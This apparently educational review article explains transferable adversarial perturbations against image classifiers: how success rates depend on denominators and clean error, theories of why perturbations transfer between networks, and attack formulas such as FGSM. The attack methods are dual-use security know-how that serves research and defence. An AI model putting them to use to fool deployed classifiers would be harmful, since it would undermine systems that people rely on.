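# Transferable adversarial image perturbations and how visible they are

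## Transfer attacks and how their success is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small change made to an image so that a classifier, a program that labels images, will mislabel it. To compute one, an attacker normally needs a neural network whose inner workings they can inspect. The altered image often causes errors in other networks too, including ones the attacker has never had access to. Researchers call this transfer.

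An attacker with a copy of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, starts with a photograph that ResNet-50 labels correctly. In ten small steps, the attacker computes how to shift each pixel value by at most 16 on the 0 to 255 scale so that ResNet-50 mislabels the photograph. The attack transfers if VGG-16, an older classifier with a different design that played no part in the computation, also mislabels the shifted photograph. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran this procedure on 1,000 photographs with a common baseline attack. ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.9% of the perturbed photographs, VGG-16 mislabelled 57.9%, and ViT, a very different kind of network, mislabelled 14.5%.

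ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across the image so that each layer combines values from neighbouring positions. ViT, PiT, Swin and Visformer are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and use an operation called attention to combine information from patches that may be far apart. With the baseline attack, perturbations from ResNet-50 transferred less well to the transformers, with success rates of 14.5% to 28.1%, compared with 37.4% to 57.9% on the other three convolutional networks. OPS, a much stronger attack in the same benchmark, reached 90.6% on ViT.

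### What the attacker computes

The classifier $f$ is a network that takes an image $x$, represented as a list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Its answer is the label with the highest probability. The loss $L(f(x), y)$ measures how poorly the output fits the true label $y$. It is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to $y$. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

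The input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, lists for every pixel value how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Training uses the same calculus the other way round: it keeps the images as they are and adjusts the network's weights to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to drive the loss up. Since any classifier will fail if the image changes enough, the attacker also works under a limit, the perturbation bound $\varepsilon$:

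$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f_s(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\|\delta\|_p$ is its size under a chosen norm, and $f_s$ is the surrogate network, whose gradients the attacker uses. The attack is white-box if the attacker tests the result on $f_s$ itself, and a transfer attack if the attacker tests it on another network, the victim $f_v$. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known adversarial image, a white-box example in which the network GoogLeNet labels a панda a gibbon after a faint pattern is added to the picture. The formula does not include $f_v$, so an attacker can solve the maximisation perfectly and still not know whether $f_v$ will misread the image.

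Transfer attacks are one of several ways to attack a network without access to its internals. Other methods send the network many trial images and use the probabilities or labels it returns, while a strict transfer attack sends none.

The formula describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the victim outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label $t$ in advance and minimises $L(f_s(x+\delta), t)$ instead. The attack then transfers only if the victim outputs $t$. If the target is "gibbon" and the victim labels a panda image "sofa", the attack has failed. Wang and colleagues use 300 steps for targeted attacks and ten for untargeted ones.

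### The limit on the perturbation

Nearly all the limits on perturbation size in this literature use the L∞ norm or the L2 norm. Suppose three pixels have grey values of 100, 150 and 200, and the perturbation (4, −4, 2) changes them to 104, 146 and 202. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel, ignoring sign, which is here 4. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is here √(16 + 16 + 4) = 6.

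The perturbation (0, 6, 0) changes only one pixel. Its L2 norm is also 6, but its L∞ norm is 6 rather than 4. An L∞ limit of 4 therefore allows the previous perturbation but not this one, while an L2 limit of 6 allows both. The L∞ limit also allows (4, 4, 4), whose L2 norm is about 6.9. Under an L∞ limit, changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so an attacker has good reason to change every pixel by the full amount. Under an L2 limit, a larger change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others, so it is better to concentrate the changes where the network is most sensitive.

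The benchmark figures above are for attacks with an L∞ limit of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, which many papers write as 16/255, or about 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and an attack may change every one of them by up to 16.

Papers commonly describe such perturbations as imperceptible, mostly on the basis of $\varepsilon$ alone. Wang and colleagues, for example, describe adversarial examples as images with an imperceptible perturbation, and their evaluation metric is the attack success rate. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) states that the L∞ limit does not ensure imperceptibility, because two perturbations within the same limit can look very different. The limited testing on people gives little support to the claim of imperceptibility. In a user study in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight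 viewers judged 91.5% of clean photographs to be originals, but only 11.5% and 19.2% of the images from two attacks that work on pixel values. The panel was small, and casual viewers would probably notice less, because the question told the panel to look for tampering.

### Success rates and their denominators

The attack success rate is the share of perturbed images that the victim network misclassifies. Papers differ in which images they include in the total, and this choice can change the rate substantially.

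Suppose an attacker perturbs 1,000 photographs that the surrogate classifies correctly. After perturbation, the surrogate misclassifies 600 of them. The victim misclassifies 200 of the original photographs, including 120 of those 600, and still misclassifies all 200 after perturbation. The perturbations cause it to misclassify 300 more, all among the 600.

| Images in the denominator | Number | Victim misreads | Success rate |
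|---|---|---|---|
| All perturbed images | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| Images the victim read correctly when clean | 800 | 300 | 37.5% |
| Images that fooled the surrogate | 600 | 420 | 70% |
| Images that meet both conditions | 480 | 300 | 62.5% |

One attack on one victim has produced four success rates, from 37.5% to 70%, each useful for a different purpose. An attacker who submits every image will see the victim misclassify half of them. An attacker who first tests the images on the surrogate and submits only those that fool it will see a 70% success rate. The perturbations themselves caused errors on 37.5% of the images that the victim otherwise classified correctly.

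Wang and colleagues calculate success as a share of all adversarial images. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a "fooling rate" as a share of only the images that already fooled the surrogate. However, the survey's glossary defines the term as a percentage of images, without that condition. A reader who compares figures from different papers can easily be comparing the measure in the first row of the table with the one in the third.

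The effect is large in real data too. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) made perturbations on one copy of Inception-v3 with an L∞ limit of 16 and tested them on a second copy, trained separately from a different random start. With an iterative attack that pushed each image towards the label to which the first copy gave the lowest probability, the second copy misclassified 32% of all perturbed images, but 13% of those that the first copy had classified correctly when clean and misclassified when perturbed.

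The filter lowered the rate here, whereas it raised it in the invented case, probably because it also removed images that the first copy misclassified even without a perturbation. Inception-v3 labelled about 78% of clean images correctly and about 22% incorrectly, and two copies of the same design tend to misclassify the same images. A rough calculation fits this explanation: 13% of the 78% is about 10 percentage points, and mistakes on clean images would account for roughly the remaining 22 of the 32 points. If this explanation is right, the attack did not cause most of the apparent transfer.

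The denominator can also affect whether one attack looks better than another. In the same experiment, a single-step attack, which uses only one gradient, beat a basic iterative attack by 56% to 46% among the filtered images. Over all images the two were almost level, at 52% and 51%. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that single-step attacks transfer better, and the filtered count supports this far more strongly than the unfiltered one. The 2026 benchmark also supports it, at least for the plainest iterative attack. From ResNet-50 to VGG-16, with all images in the denominator, Wang and colleagues measured 54.6% for the single-step attack and 36.5% for the iterative one. Their iterative attack with momentum, the baseline in the opening example, did better than either.

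### Clean error

A network's clean error is the share of unperturbed images it misclassifies. Without it, readers can't tell how much of an attack's success rate is due to the perturbation. If the clean error is 20%, for example, a perturbation that did nothing would still have a 20% success rate over all images.

If the clean error $c$ is known, and if the perturbations do not accidentally correct any of the victim's mistakes, then a success rate $s$ over all images converts into a rate over the images that the victim could read:

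$$\frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

With $s$ = 50% and $c$ = 20% this gives 30/80, or 37.5%, as in the table. The correction matters most when the success rate is low and the victim model has a high clean error. At a success rate of 95%, the converted figure stays between 93% and 95% whether the clean error was 2% or 20%. At a success rate of 25%, it is about 23% with a clean error of 2% but only about 6% with a clean error of 20%.

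The 14.5% on ViT in the opening example is low enough that clean errors could account for much of it, since it includes any photograph ViT misclassified without an attack. In the same benchmark, the plain iterative attack scored 7.5% on ViT, and a network's clean error is unlikely to be much higher than its error under a weak attack. So at least about half of the 14.5% is probably due to transfer. Clean error also differs between victims, so a table that omits it can make an inaccurate network look easy to attack.

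### The first observations

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" and reported transfer. Their formulation is the reverse of the one above, in that they fixed the wrong label and searched for the smallest perturbation, in the L2 norm, that would produce it.

In their most telling experiment, they split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and a third network on the second half. Each network misread about 2% of clean test images. They then perturbed the test images until one of the first-half networks misread all of them. The other first-half network misread 26.2% of these perturbed images, and the second-half network misread 5.9%. Random noise of about the same strength produced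 error rates of only 2.2% to 2.6%, so sensitivity to random noise doesn't explain even the 5.9% rate. When they scaled the perturbations up from an average strength of about 0.06 to 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the two rates rose to 98% and 43%. Random noise at that strength still produced error rates below 3%.

Szegedy and colleagues reported clean error and noise baselines beside their results, so readers can also see where transfer failed. In a companion experiment, they tested perturbations made for a small network with two hidden layers on a heavily regularised linear classifier. The classifier misclassified 21.1% of the perturbed images, about the same as its 21.2% error on clean training images. A larger two-layer network misclassified only 6.6% of the same perturbed images, but this is evidence of transfer because its clean training error was zero.

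Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called this generalisation across architectures and training sets the most intriguing fact about adversarial examples. It became a practical concern when Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used it against classifiers that companies hosted online. They uploaded MNIST to MetaMind, a commercial service that trained a network on it and returned only labels. Then, in the role of an attacker with no access to that network or its training data, they built a substitute:

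1. They gathered a small starting set, either 150 MNIST test images or 100 digits that they drew themselves on a laptop trackpad.
2. They asked the MetaMind network to label the set, and trained their own network on those labels.
3. They made new inputs by moving each image a little way in the direction to which the substitute's output was most sensitive, sent these off for labels, and trained again.

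After six rounds, the substitutes classified only 81.2% and 67.0% of test digits correctly, but they worked well as surrogates. MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the images perturbed on the first substitute and 78.72% of those perturbed on the second. Its accuracy on clean images was 94.97%, so its ordinary errors can explain only about five percentage points of either figure. Papernot and colleagues used "success rate" for errors on the substitute and "transferability" for errors on the victim, which is the opposite of present usage.

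Their bound was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 on the 0 to 255 scale, nearly five times the limit now standard for photographs. They described the perturbation as one that does not affect human recognition, which is a weaker claim than imperceptibility because a person can read a digit through plainly visible noise.

The substitute did not have to resemble the victim closely. When the substitute used logistic regression, a linear method, the same procedure produced error rates of 96.19% on a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google. In a companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), neural networks and logistic regression could both be trained to substitute for every type of classifier in the study except decision trees.

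## Why a perturbation made on one network fools another

The attacker's formula contains the surrogate's loss and not the victim's, so a perturbation can transfer only if the two networks respond to some of the same changes in the image. Their input gradients give a simple way to measure how far they do. Over a small enough distance, a network's loss is close to a straight-line function of the pixel values, and a perturbation $\delta$ changes the victim's loss by roughly

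$$\Delta L_v \approx \delta^\top g_v$$

where $g_v$ is the victim's input gradient at the clean image. In words: multiply the change in each pixel value by the victim's slope for that value, and add up the results.

Under an L2 limit, the best small step on the surrogate goes the full distance $\varepsilon$ along the surrogate's own gradient, $g_s$. Putting that step into the formula gives

$$\Delta L_v \approx \varepsilon\,\|g_v\|_2\,\cos\theta, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{g_s^\top g_v}{\|g_s\|_2\,\|g_v\|_2}$$

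Demontis, Melis and colleagues derived this result in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018). The cosine is 1 for a white-box attack on the victim, so it is the fraction of the white-box increase in loss that a transferred attack achieves. When the cosine is 0, the step doesn't change the victim's loss, and when it is negative, the step lowers the loss.

In the 150,528 dimensions of a 224 by 224 colour image, nearly all pairs of directions are close to perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions averages zero, and its typical size is one over the square root of the number of dimensions, here about 0.0026. If two networks had unrelated gradients, a perturbation made on one would typically change the other's loss by about a quarter of one percent as much as a white-box attack would, and half the time it would lower the loss instead of raising it.

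Suppose instead that the cosine between the two networks' gradients is 0.1, almost forty times the chance level. Suppose also that the victim's margin, the amount its loss must rise before its label changes, is 2, and that its gradient has a norm of 4, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. A white-box attack then needs a perturbation with an L2 norm of 2/4 = 0.5, while a transfer attack needs 2/(4 × 0.1) = 5. If the surrogate has the same margin and gradient norm, a perturbation of 0.5 also fools the surrogate, so an attacker who stops at the surrogate's first error has a perturbation one tenth the size needed to fool the victim.

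A perturbation of norm 0.5, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by a third of a grey level on the 0 to 255 scale, while one of norm 5 changes each by about 3.3. At the chance cosine of 0.0026, the change would be about 128, half the range. The basic reason transferable perturbations are more visible is that only a tenth of the perturbation's length points in the direction to which the victim network responds, while all of it alters the image.

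Most attacks on photographs use an L∞ limit, under which the best small step moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of the surrogate's gradient. This changes the surviving fraction from a cosine to the share of the victim's total absolute slope that falls on pixel values where the two gradients agree in sign, minus the share where they disagree. If 55% of the slope falls where the signs agree, the fraction is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, and the attacker again needs ten times the white-box limit.

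### Where the straight-line picture fails

The approximation is good for small perturbations, but for larger ones only if the loss curves little. An L∞ limit of 16 allows an L2 norm of about 24 on a 224 by 224 image, and a deep network's gradient can change a lot over that distance. Iterative attacks recompute the gradient after every step, so the finished perturbation no longer lies along the initial gradient, and a cosine measured at the clean image describes only the first step.

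Transfer between two networks can be much stronger in one direction than in the other, whereas cosine similarity is the same in both. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) measured transfer on 5,000 photographs that all its networks classified correctly, so its figures don't count mistakes the networks made without a perturbation. With an L∞ limit of 15 and five steps, perturbations made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 on 58.7% of images, while those made on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 on 15.9%.

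The formula allows for some of this, because victims differ in gradient norm and margin, and the L∞ version of the fraction need not be symmetric. But DenseNet-121 was not an especially hard victim, since perturbations from a third network, ResNet-18, fooled it 49.2% of the time, against 58.0% for VGG-13. The problem was that VGG-13 was a poor surrogate for all the networks outside its family, although its perturbations fooled the closely related VGG-16 on 90.7% of images.

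Taking five steps instead of one lowered the success rate from 19.1% to 15.9% when perturbations made on VGG-13 were tested on DenseNet-121, but raised it from 47.6% to 58.7% in the reverse direction. Plausibly, after the first step the attack on VGG-13 followed bumps in the loss that other networks do not have. Wu and colleagues found that small-scale roughness in the surrogate's loss harms transfer, and that averaging the gradient over nearby points improves transfer.

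### Gradient alignment and model complexity

Demontis and colleagues treat this roughness as a third factor, alongside the size of the victim's gradient and the cosine. They measure it as the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given image when they retrain it on fresh samples of the same data. If the variance is high, the loss peak the attacker finds may be specific to that trained copy and absent even from a second copy of the same design.

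They tested the three factors on MNIST eights and nines. They trained the victim on 5,900 images and the surrogate on a different 5,900, and allowed perturbations up to an L2 norm of 5. Their classifiers included linear models, random forests and small neural networks. Each type had a complex version and a simpler one, which usually had stronger regularisation, a training penalty that keeps the learned function smooth. Among the classifiers they could attack through gradients, the simpler version of each type had smaller input gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. Perturbations transferred better when the surrogate's gradients aligned more closely with the victim's, and simpler surrogates were typically better than complex ones.

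The digit networks of Wu and colleagues show the same pattern. Perturbations made on a network with no hidden layers, which is a linear classifier, fooled a network with eight hidden layers 64.4% of the time, while perturbations made on the eight-layer network fooled the linear classifier 31.2% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, perturbations transferred from ResNet-44 and ResNet-56 to the shallower ResNet-20 were exceptions.

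An MNIST image has only 784 values, so the chance level for the cosine is about 0.036, some fourteen times higher than for a 224 by 224 photograph. A cosine that is modest for digits would therefore be remarkably high for photographs, and we can't infer from the digit experiments what level to expect for photographs.

*Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (2019) studies "entangled" networks, whose training encourages images of different classes to mix together in the hidden layers. This training disrupted the alignment of attack gradients between networks. On a two-dimensional map, the attack gradients of two ordinary networks fall into the same clusters, but the clusters no longer match when one or both networks are entangled. The paper concludes that white-box attacks on entangled networks remain possible but that transferable perturbations are harder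 to find. The map is weaker evidence than a table of cosines between the gradients would be, because such maps distort angles.

Measuring gradient alignment does not explain why networks that start from different random weights, and often have different designs, end up with gradients far more alike than expected by chance. The remaining accounts are attempts to explain this similarity.

### Similar weights

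Goodfellow and colleagues began with a linear unit, which computes $w^\top x$ from an input $x$ and a list of weights $w$. A perturbation $\delta$ adds $w^\top \delta$ to the result. If every pixel value moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the result grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of values. For a 224 by 224 colour image with an average weight size of 0.01, moving each value by one grey level (1/255) adds about 5.9. Random noise of the same size typically changes the result by only about 0.015, because its contributions mostly cancel. This is why random noise did so little harm in the early MNIST experiments.

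"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that deep networks behave much like linear models because their designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. On this view, the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact image it produces. Any direction that has a positive dot product with the gradient of the victim's loss will fool the network if the step is long enough, and the images that a network misreads form broad regions instead of scattered pockets. In one experiment, moving an image of a digit steadily along such a direction produced a wrong label that persisted over a wide range of distances.

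Broad regions explain why a second network also errs, but not why it often picks the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this happens because networks trained on the same task all come to resemble one linear classifier, whose weights change little from one training sample to another. To test the idea, they perturbed images of digits using a deep network, then tested them on two shallow classifiers, a linear one and a radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs near stored examples. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the radial one.

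The gap fits the hypothesis, though Goodfellow and colleagues say the hypothesis does not account for every shared mistake. Some agreement would arise anyway because some digits look alike. A damaged 4, for example, looks more like a 9 than a 0. The experiment has no baseline for how much agreement this similarity would produce. The split-data experiment of Szegedy and colleagues is also some evidence against the idea of stable weights. Far fewer perturbations transferred to the victim trained on the other half of the digits, although that victim also differed in size.

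### Nearby boundaries and shared directions

A decision boundary is the surface, in the space of all possible images, where a classifier's label changes. If two networks' boundaries are close together, a perturbation that goes slightly past one will usually cross the other. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distance between boundaries on MNIST for a linear classifier, a support vector machine and a neural network. They moved each digit in three directions: towards the nearest digit of another class, along an adversarial perturbation, and towards a random image with a different label. For most pairs and directions, the gap between the two classifiers' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the digit to either boundary.

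With two ordinary neural networks, the average distance to the surrogate's boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64 in L2 norm, and the average gap between that boundary and the victim's was 0.32. Making the perturbation about 20% larger was therefore enough, on average, for it to transfer, far less than the tenfold increase in the worked example. The gaps were much larger when the surrogate was a support vector machine, which Tramèr and colleagues attribute to how their software handled multiple classes.

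Tramèr and colleagues also asked how many separate directions two networks share. The cosine formula limits this number, because the squared cosines between any one gradient and a set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. If each direction must have a cosine of at least $\alpha$, the set can contain at most $1/\alpha^2$ directions, which is 25 for a cosine of 0.2 and 100 for 0.1. The team constructed such sets and tested every direction in them, again with a norm of 5.

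| Pair of MNIST networks | Perpendicular directions that fool the surrogate | Of these, directions that also fool the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 |

The often-quoted 25-dimensional shared subspace is an average for one pair of small fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the victim 89%. The convolutional pair, which is closer to the networks that classify photographs, shared about two directions. Random mixtures still fooled the victim 63% of the time, so a perturbation can transfer even when the overlap is small. All these tests used perturbations that are large for such small images, with a norm of 5 over 784 values, or about 46 grey levels per value.

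To find the limits of transfer, Tramèr and colleagues ran one experiment without a surrogate. They computed the average image of MNIST threes and of sevens, then shifted every digit towards the average of the other class by a norm of 4. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39%, a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%, and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. Part of what transfers is evidently a property of the data that any accurate classifier of certain kinds must learn.

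In another experiment, a linear classifier and a quadratic one, which can also use products of pixel values, were trained on the same images of threes and sevens. Perturbations transferred between the two more than 60% of the time. Two central pixels in every image were then altered to have opposite signs in threes and the same sign in sevens. The product of the two pixels now identified the digit perfectly, but neither pixel was informative alone, so only the quadratic classifier could use them. A small perturbation could still fool each classifier, but it no longer worked on the other. Two accurate but fragile classifiers trained on identical data therefore need not share their weaknesses if they rely on different features.

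### Predictive features that people do not see

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the shared weaknesses come from real patterns in the data. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label. Some of these patterns, which people do not notice, are "non-robust", meaning that they predict the label well on natural images but a small perturbation can reverse them.

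In one experiment, researchers perturbed training photographs until a standard network gave each one a chosen wrong label, then relabelled each photograph with that wrong label. To a person, the whole new training set looks mislabelled. Yet new networks trained only on this set classified ordinary, unperturbed test photographs far better than chance. The perturbations must have contained something that also predicts the label in natural images. That would explain transfer, because networks of different designs trained on similar data tend to learn the same patterns.

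The journal *Distill* published a set of replies to the experiment. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper on the dispute, even the groups that began as sceptics could not refute the experiment and ended up replicating and extending it. Preetum Nakkiran's reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, limited the experiment's scope by constructing perturbations that fooled the network they came from but did not transfer to other networks or teach a new network anything useful. Perturbations can thus exploit either patterns in the data or quirks of a single network.

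One weakness of this account is that researchers cannot identify the features directly and have to infer them from what networks learn. The claim that networks share non-robust features can then simply restate that perturbations transfer between them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* mentions high-frequency patterns spread across the whole image as one candidate, and researchers can measure whether networks depend on the same frequency bands.

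### Interference between features

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) offers a more recent explanation, based on the observation that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. ResNet-18, for example, computes scores for 1,000 labels from 512 numbers. The directions that represent different features therefore cannot all be perpendicular, so a change in one feature also affects the readings of others.

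For example, a network can represent three features in two dimensions as directions 120 degrees apart. The cosine between any two directions is −0.5, so raising the second feature by 1 lowers the reading of the first by 0.5. An attacker can therefore suppress the first feature without changing it directly, by adding small amounts of the other two. Natural images rarely contain such combinations, so this interference does little harm in ordinary use.

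Stevinson and colleagues tested this on an artificial task in which they could calculate the best perturbation from the angles. In the main version, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the network has to compress the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, then name the class with the most evidence. The perturbations found by a standard iterative attack had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated optimum. When they widened the layer so that each class had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attack attempts succeeded.

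They then trained pairs of networks from different random starts, and varied only how the features occurred together in the data:

- When features occurred independently, each network arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred.
- When features occurred in fixed pairs, the arrangements were partly alike and 33% transferred.
- When co-occurrence linked all the features in a ring, the networks arrived at almost the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

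Of these studies, this one most clearly demonstrates a cause of transfer, because Stevinson and colleagues controlled the cause directly. But the three percentages come from the artificial task, and the evidence for image classifiers is more indirect. For that, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the angles between classes predicted a perturbation's side effects on the other classes well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. The narrowest network was also a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy against 89.3%. Networks from different random starts developed similar patterns of angles, which this explanation of transfer requires.

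Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. Their results support this caution, since attacks still succeeded on the ten-dimensional network, where interference between the output classes explained little of what the perturbations did.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on internal representations

Two networks can store the same features in differently rotated coordinates. Stevinson and colleagues prove for their linear case that this rotation does not change the best input perturbation. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows that the rotation makes a large difference if the attacker changes the internal representation instead.

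The proof uses a network that turns an image into a list of internal values $\phi(x)$ and takes their weighted sum, $w^\top \phi(x)$. A second network stores $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix, and uses the weights $Q^\top w$. The matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every image, and any change to the pixels has the same effect on both outputs. If the attacker instead adds the same $\delta$ to the internal values of each network, the first network's output changes by $w^\top \delta$ and the second's by $w^\top Q\,\delta$. These changes are equal only if the two representations line up in a particular way.

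If $Q$ is a random rotation, the fraction of the damage that transfers is again the cosine between two random directions. For 512 internal values, this cosine is typically about 0.044 in size, and half the time it has the wrong sign. The calculation is the same as for unrelated input gradients, but here the attack fails to transfer even though the networks compute the same function.

Gupta and colleagues checked this on ten ResNet-18 networks that had about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and differed only in their random start. For each attack, they computed one perturbation to push 20 images of one class towards a chosen wrong class. Perturbations of the pixels worked about as well on other networks as on the surrogates, or slightly worse. Perturbations of the internal values worked on the surrogates but much less well on other networks. Those at the first layer they tested occasionally transferred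 partly, perhaps because the networks' representations have not diverged much by that point.

The proof assumes that the two networks compute the same function. It does not explain why separately trained networks come close to doing so, which is the question the other accounts try to answer. The experiment used a single architecture, which favours transfer. The distinction depends on what the attacker changes. An attack that uses a surrogate's hidden layers to decide how to alter the pixels is still an attack on the input, so the negative result does not apply to it.

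### What extra computing power guarantees

The explanations so far concern particular networks. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, ask when a single attack must exist that works on every network in a class. They measure computing power by the size of a circuit, meaning the number of elementary logic operations in it. Their main theorem covers any classification task that a circuit of size $\sqrt{S}/(4\log S)$ can learn, producing models that circuits of size at most $S$ can run. For every such task, at least one of two things exists:

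1. A transferable attack, of size proportional to $S$. It sends a batch of inputs on which every defender much smaller than $\sqrt{S}$ makes many errors, although no such defender can tell the batch from natural inputs.
2. An adversarial defence, of size proportional to $S$. It publishes a classifier and a detection rule, and every attacker much smaller than $\sqrt{S}$ either fails to cause many errors or sends batches that the rule flags at a different rate from natural ones.

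If $S$ is a trillion operations, its square root is a million, so the winning side has roughly the square of its opponents' resources. "Many errors" can mean fairly few. With one choice of constants, the attack causes errors on 21% of its batch and changes the flag rate by at most 0.02. The corresponding defence can be wrong on 54% of an attacker's batch without violating its guarantee.

Greater resources do not guarantee a transferable attack, even for classification, because the theorem does not establish whether a given task has a transferable attack or the kind of defence it describes. For generative tasks, where a question can have many valid answers, Gluch and colleagues construct a case with neither when the gap in resources is slightly less than quadratic. This construction depends on cryptographic assumptions.

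The theorem requires the attacker's inputs to be indistinguishable from natural ones to a bounded defender, but they don't have to be altered copies of particular images, and it sets no limit on pixel changes. It therefore doesn't explain why a perturbation made on ResNet-50 fools VGG-16, or provide a method for making one that does.

### Which explanations are compatible

Most of the accounts fit together because they describe different stages of the same process. Patterns in the data influence which features a network learns and how it arranges them, and these determine its gradients and boundaries. If networks share non-robust features, their gradients should align, and if their margins are also similar, their boundaries should lie close together. The case in which Tramèr and colleagues deliberately made transfer fail fits too, because their two classifiers had learned different features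 from the same images.

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the fragility to the data, arguing that a pattern is non-robust because a small change to the image reverses it. Stevinson and colleagues argue that it depends on the network, and that the same feature may be robust in a network that gives it its own direction but fragile in one where it overlaps with other features. The two views imply different outcomes for a wider network trained on the same data. Widening the layer removed the attacks in the artificial task but not in the image classifiers.

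Wu and colleagues argue that similar boundaries cannot fully explain transfer, because similarity is symmetric but perturbations don't transfer equally well in both directions. This objection is strong against a loose claim that the boundaries are similar, but weaker against the distances that Tramèr and colleagues measured. They measured those distances along a direction computed on the surrogate, which changes when the two networks are swapped. The direction computed on a smooth surrogate can therefore lead to a boundary that both networks share, while one computed on a rough surrogate leads elsewhere.

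We don't know how much each factor contributes on modern networks, partly because the evidence is narrow. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, list ten theories of transfer with the experiments behind each. Neither the gradient-similarity theory nor the shared-subspace theory had been tested on an image set larger than MNIST, and none of the ten had been tested on vision transformers. Measuring how similar two networks are is a safer way to predict transfer between them than relying on any of the theories.

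### Why targeted attacks transfer less

Gu and colleagues count a targeted attack as transferring only if both the surrogate and the victim output the chosen label $t$. With 1,000 labels, $t$ must therefore score higher on the victim than all 999 others, while an untargeted attack succeeds if the victim outputs any of the 999 incorrect labels.

A targeted attack can need a much larger perturbation than an untargeted one. Suppose the victim gives a photograph of a terrier a score of 10 for "terrier", 8 for "spaniel" and 2 for the attacker's target, "teapot". Each unit of a perturbation from the surrogate lowers the victim's "terrier" score by 1, raises "teapot" by 1 and, as a side effect, raises "spaniel" by 0.5. "Spaniel" overtakes "terrier" after 1.33 units, so the untargeted attack succeeds. "Teapot" overtakes "terrier" after 4 units but does not overtake "spaniel" until 12. If "spaniel"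 had risen on the surrogate, the attacker could have seen it and chosen a direction that avoided it, but the attacker cannot see the victim's scores.

The interference account predicts such side effects. Pushing towards one class also moves others, by amounts that depend on how the network arranges its classes, so a victim network with a somewhat different arrangement may rank another label first. If the arrangements are nearly the same, this problem should mostly disappear. Gupta and colleagues' targeted pixel perturbations transferred almost without loss between ten-class networks that differed only in their random initialization.

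## Iterative attacks in pixel space

A pixel-space attack takes its gradient steps in pixel values and sets its limit in pixel values too. The simplest one is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_s(x),\, y)\big)$$

The attacker computes the surrogate's input gradient once, then changes every pixel value by the whole bound, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. With a bound of 16, a value of 100 becomes 116 or 84.

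FGSM uses the gradient at the clean image, which poorly predicts the loss 16 grey levels away, so the attack often fails even on the surrogate. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, FGSM fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on only 49.2% of the images and VGG-16 on 54.6%.

Iterative FGSM (I-FGSM) replaces the single long step with $T$ short ones of size $\alpha$, and recomputes the gradient after each:

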